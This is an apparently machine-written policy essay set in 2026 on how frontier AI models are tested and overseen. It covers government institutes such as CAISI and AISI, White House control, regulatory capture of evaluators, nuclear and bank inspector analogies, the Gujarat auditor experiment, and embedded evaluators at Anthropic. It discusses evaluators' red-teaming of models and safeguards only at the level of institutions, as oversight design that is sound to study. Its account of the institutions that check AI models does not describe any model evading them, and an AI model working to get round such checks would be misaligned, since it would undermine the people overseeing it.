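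Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions on issues such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these decisions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center thinks the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion. He warns that this framing pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

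There is some evidence for the first fear, since the order to stop publishing in June reportedly came from White House officials. No report has shown that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders have no way to notice such a change when a body publishes nothing.

The argument for closeness is that it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more funding. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which supports the argument about influence. If the centre's scientists had taken part in the discussions, they could at least have told officials how much the jailbreak added to an attacker's abilities. The argument about funding is weaker so far. Kratsios supports a larger budget, but Congress has to approve it, and the centre still had $10 million in November.

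Britain has also moved its testers close to the head of government. The AI Security Institute (AISI) now belongs to the department that serves the prime minister, and on 29 November it wrote directly to Andy Burnham. Downing Street published the letter the next day. This arrangement has its own risks, because a prime minister who wants to lead international negotiations on AI could be tempted to use AISI's findings selectively. The important difference for now is that AISI still publishes reports that embarrass developers and sometimes AISI itself.

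### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, in a post reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group with Emil Michael of the War Department and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. None of the four is from the Commerce Department. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

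Clayton said the force, which is not a testing laboratory, had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Its charter also requires it to review how agencies learn of breaches and other incidents, and to suggest better responses under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The report could therefore determine whether CAISSI grows, merges into another body or loses its work to the security agencies.

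The force has a built-in conflict because it must protect Americans from AI while keeping the country ahead in developing it. Clayton argues that the two goals are compatible because being first will help the United States deal with the risks. That may be true over several years, but in the week before a launch, a serious test result can force officials to choose between the goals, and testers who report to people responsible for the country's lead may hesitate to pass it on. Congress could reduce this pressure by giving the centre's director a fixed term and the right to send findings to the relevant committees without White House approval.

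### How companies gain influence over testers

Testers can also lose their independence to the companies they examine. Economists call this regulatory capture when it happens to a public agency. It can happen without bribery, since an evaluator who needs the developer's permission to see the next model may soften the wording of a report without being asked. METR's investigators admitted that worry about future access had influenced some of their decisions about the Hugging Face report.

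Personal ties can also compromise a tester's independence. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or have friends who do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but it could still have the links Sacks describes. Its critical findings about OpenAI don't show whether it is independent of Anthropic.

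Testers who hope to work for a developer later may avoid antagonising it, although they could also try to impress it by finding problems that others had missed. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving from industry into auditing and back. Such a rule would conflict with the tours of duty that Kratsios wants, because a machine-learning engineer who had to spend a year out of the industry after leaving government would probably not apply for a government post.

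Governments can also come to depend on gifts and contractors. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is more than the £180 million over three years that AISI was due to receive before the October increase in its funding. The lab will detect and track biological threats and does not test these companies' models, but ministers may find it harder to be strict with companies that support one of their main projects.

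CAISI's arrangement with Scale AI carries a smaller risk of this kind. Scale builds testing tools for companies as well as governments. It worked with the centre on the DualChem benchmark under a research agreement from February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, who heads Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that Scale could build similar tests in any area, but that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division is sensible as long as the centre keeps enough experts to recognise a bad test.

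### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Other regulators have put inspectors inside companies for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, normally at least two at each site. They work for the commission, and the plant has no say in who they are. Federal rules give them the same immediate access to the plant as a regular employee. The plant must also keep staff from warning one another when an inspector arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have discussed having their employees watch embedded evaluators at work.

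Plants pay for much of this inspection through fees to the commission, but a plant cannot lower its fees by complaining about a strict inspector. The commission has traditionally limited inspectors to seven years at one plant to keep them from growing too close to the people they see every day.

Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. The commission's staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run several weeks longer. The commission's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to reduce the financial impact on the owner, but the commission's chairman disputed that conclusion. Rotating inspectors would not have helped much, because senior officials at headquarters had agreed to the delay.

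American bank regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they can read internal records and question staff. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described New York Fed staff who were reluctant to speak up and deferred too much to the banks. These examiners had stronger legal powers and more access than AISI has, but they did not make full use of them.

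Bank regulators try to limit such deference by rotating the examiners in charge. US law also makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job with a bank they have supervised. This rule would be harder to enforce in AI, because an examiner can spend the year at one of thousands of other banks, while a frontier AI specialist has only a handful of comparable employers.

### The Gujarat experiment

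The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose a client.

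The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group continued as before. For the other, they changed the auditors' position in several ways at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
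- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the repeated measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their chimney smoke. In the repeated measurements, 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with a limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report.

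Auditors who worked for plants in both groups during the same period reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. It is less clear which change had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Random assignment without repeated measurements might have achieved much less.

### What carries over to AI

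An AI auditor whom the developer chooses and pays faces much the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat. Under a similar remedy, developers could pay into a common fund, an outside body could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model. The second team would have to keep its choice of tests secret until the first auditor had reported.

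Repeated tests would be harder to judge for AI models than for chimney smoke. When two technicians measure smoke from the same chimney and their numbers differ widely, something is probably wrong, but two skilled teams can get different results from the same model because one found a better prompt. A fund that punished every disagreement would encourage auditors to use only the most predictable methods. It would be fairer to repeat the parts that have a definite answer, such as whether the developer ran a test it described or whether a particular safeguard was switched on.

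Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign them to plants at random. There are only a few frontier developers and perhaps not many more organisations that can examine them. If three of those organisations already work for a developer's competitor, the developer will reasonably object to them. Rotation has the same drawback, because an evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI may know how Anthropic trains its next model, whereas a nuclear inspector who moves to another plant carries hardly any commercial secrets. Embedded evaluators could instead alternate between a developer and a government testing institute, or rotate within a large evaluation firm that keeps its teams apart.

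The polluting plants had another reason to take honest audits seriously: the results went to a state regulator with legal powers. AISI and CAISI have no such powers. Better auditors might still help customers and investors judge a developer, but the Gujarat results do not show how a company would respond to an honest report with no legal consequences.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic named its first partner on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the consulting company Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. The evaluators will get access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff.

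Embedding evaluators would remove some of the worst limits on outside testing. An embedded evaluator could notice a model that the company uses only internally, or a warning that managers ignored, both of which a tester who arrives a week before launch would probably miss. But the access rests on a promise from Anthropic, whereas nuclear inspectors get theirs from federal rules. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

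Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, 20 times CAISSI's budget. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, but says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". That is close to what the researchers did in Gujarat. It would be a good reform, but a company that pays its evaluator hundreds of millions of dollars in the meantime will have a lot of influence over that evaluator, which it would then have to give up.

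On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. Under these conditions, evaluators should not belong to a frontier developer or be governed by one, do other significant business with one, or accept any reward that depends on their findings. Accenture meets the first condition. The second is harder for it to meet, because it makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A damaging report about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

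The third condition depends on the contract. An agreement can promise the same fee whatever the evaluator finds, but the evaluator still knows that the client decides whether to renew it. Accenture may work for other developers and Anthropic may hire other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. This makes each company a little less dependent on the other, and two evaluators with access to the same records could check each other's conclusions. But hiring several evaluators also lets Anthropic compare them and give more work to the more lenient one.

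Anthropic is also talking to METR about having METR fund some of its embedded work itself. METR would then have less to lose financially from an unwelcome report, although it would still need Anthropic's permission to stay. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access. METR and Redwood's earlier pilot at OpenAI gives some idea of how that access could work, but it lasted only three weeks.

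### The auditors in the White House accord

The companies that signed the White House accord choose their own external auditors and have until the end of 2026 to do so. The accord also calls for an independent board committee, which would be a natural recipient of the auditor's report, as the audit committee is in ordinary company accounting. If that committee also appointed and dismissed the auditor, managers could not easily replace one who criticised them. But the committees' first reviews are not due until the end of January, so managers may well pick the first auditors at most of the companies.

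| | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear resident inspector | The commission | The commission, partly from plants' fees | The commission | The commission |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Not the plant | The regulator |
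| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for now | Either company, presumably | Anthropic; rules for wider reporting unsettled |
| METR at Anthropic, under discussion | Both | METR | Either, presumably | Not settled |
| Auditor under the accord | The developer | The developer, presumably | The developer, unless its board committee takes over | Not settled |

The arrangements in the last three rows look more like Gujarat's old audit system than its new one. The reports need not be as false as the Gujarat auditors' were, because METR and Accenture have reputations to protect and outside researchers will look for mistakes. But the Gujarat auditors also had reputations, and the plants valued a reputation for favorable reports.

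The government could change the arrangement in the last row at little cost by requiring the board committee to choose the auditor, asking to see the full report, and making the company explain publicly why it dismissed an auditor. In November, the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the accord.

### Who should do what

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments could do the work alone. The events of 2026 support much of this argument. CAISI lost two directors in four months, had to stop publishing and could not afford to audit six companies thoroughly. A private auditor can raise pay without waiting for Congress, and the White House cannot simply tell it to stop publishing.

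The argument is weaker as a case for replacing government testers. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer accepts that outside testers are useful to developers but argues that they cannot replace the government because they lack both the resources and the clearances. He is right about the clearances, since a private red team cannot check an answer about nerve agents against secret research unless a government lets it see that research. He could soon be wrong about the resources, given the spending Anthropic and Accenture plan. Governments could clear a few private specialists, but those specialists would depend on the government for clearances and on the developer for access.

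Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, governments could require audits before they buy AI systems, besides approving the auditors' standards. The requirements would be particularly strong in fields such as defence, and in some cases regulators would also receive the full reports. To protect the auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard terms that keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, which suggests that they know this is a weakness in their proposal.

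Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role remains for government testing if officials also encourage companies to set up internal evaluation teams and hire outside evaluators. One answer is to let private auditors do most of the routine work while governments run the tests that require secret knowledge and repeat a random sample of the auditors' checks. A small agency could manage this more easily than a full audit of every developer. It would need a legal right to see the auditors' records, which neither AISI nor CAISI has, and enough skilled staff to tell an honest disagreement from a careless audit.

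AISI could move in this direction, because the government wants to use part of its new money to develop technical standards. AISI would then both help write the standards and test models against them, and critics have objected to a similar overlap in the NSA's role. AISI's habit of publishing its methods makes its mistakes easier to spot, but a separate reviewer would still be useful. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. Control by a few organisations may be hard to avoid for several years because there are so few qualified evaluators.

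The two groups will also compete for the same people. If Accenture, METR and the new internal teams at six developers all hire in 2027, they will look first at researchers who already know how to test frontier models, many of whom work for AISI. Britain may spend some of its extra £120 million just on persuading them to stay.
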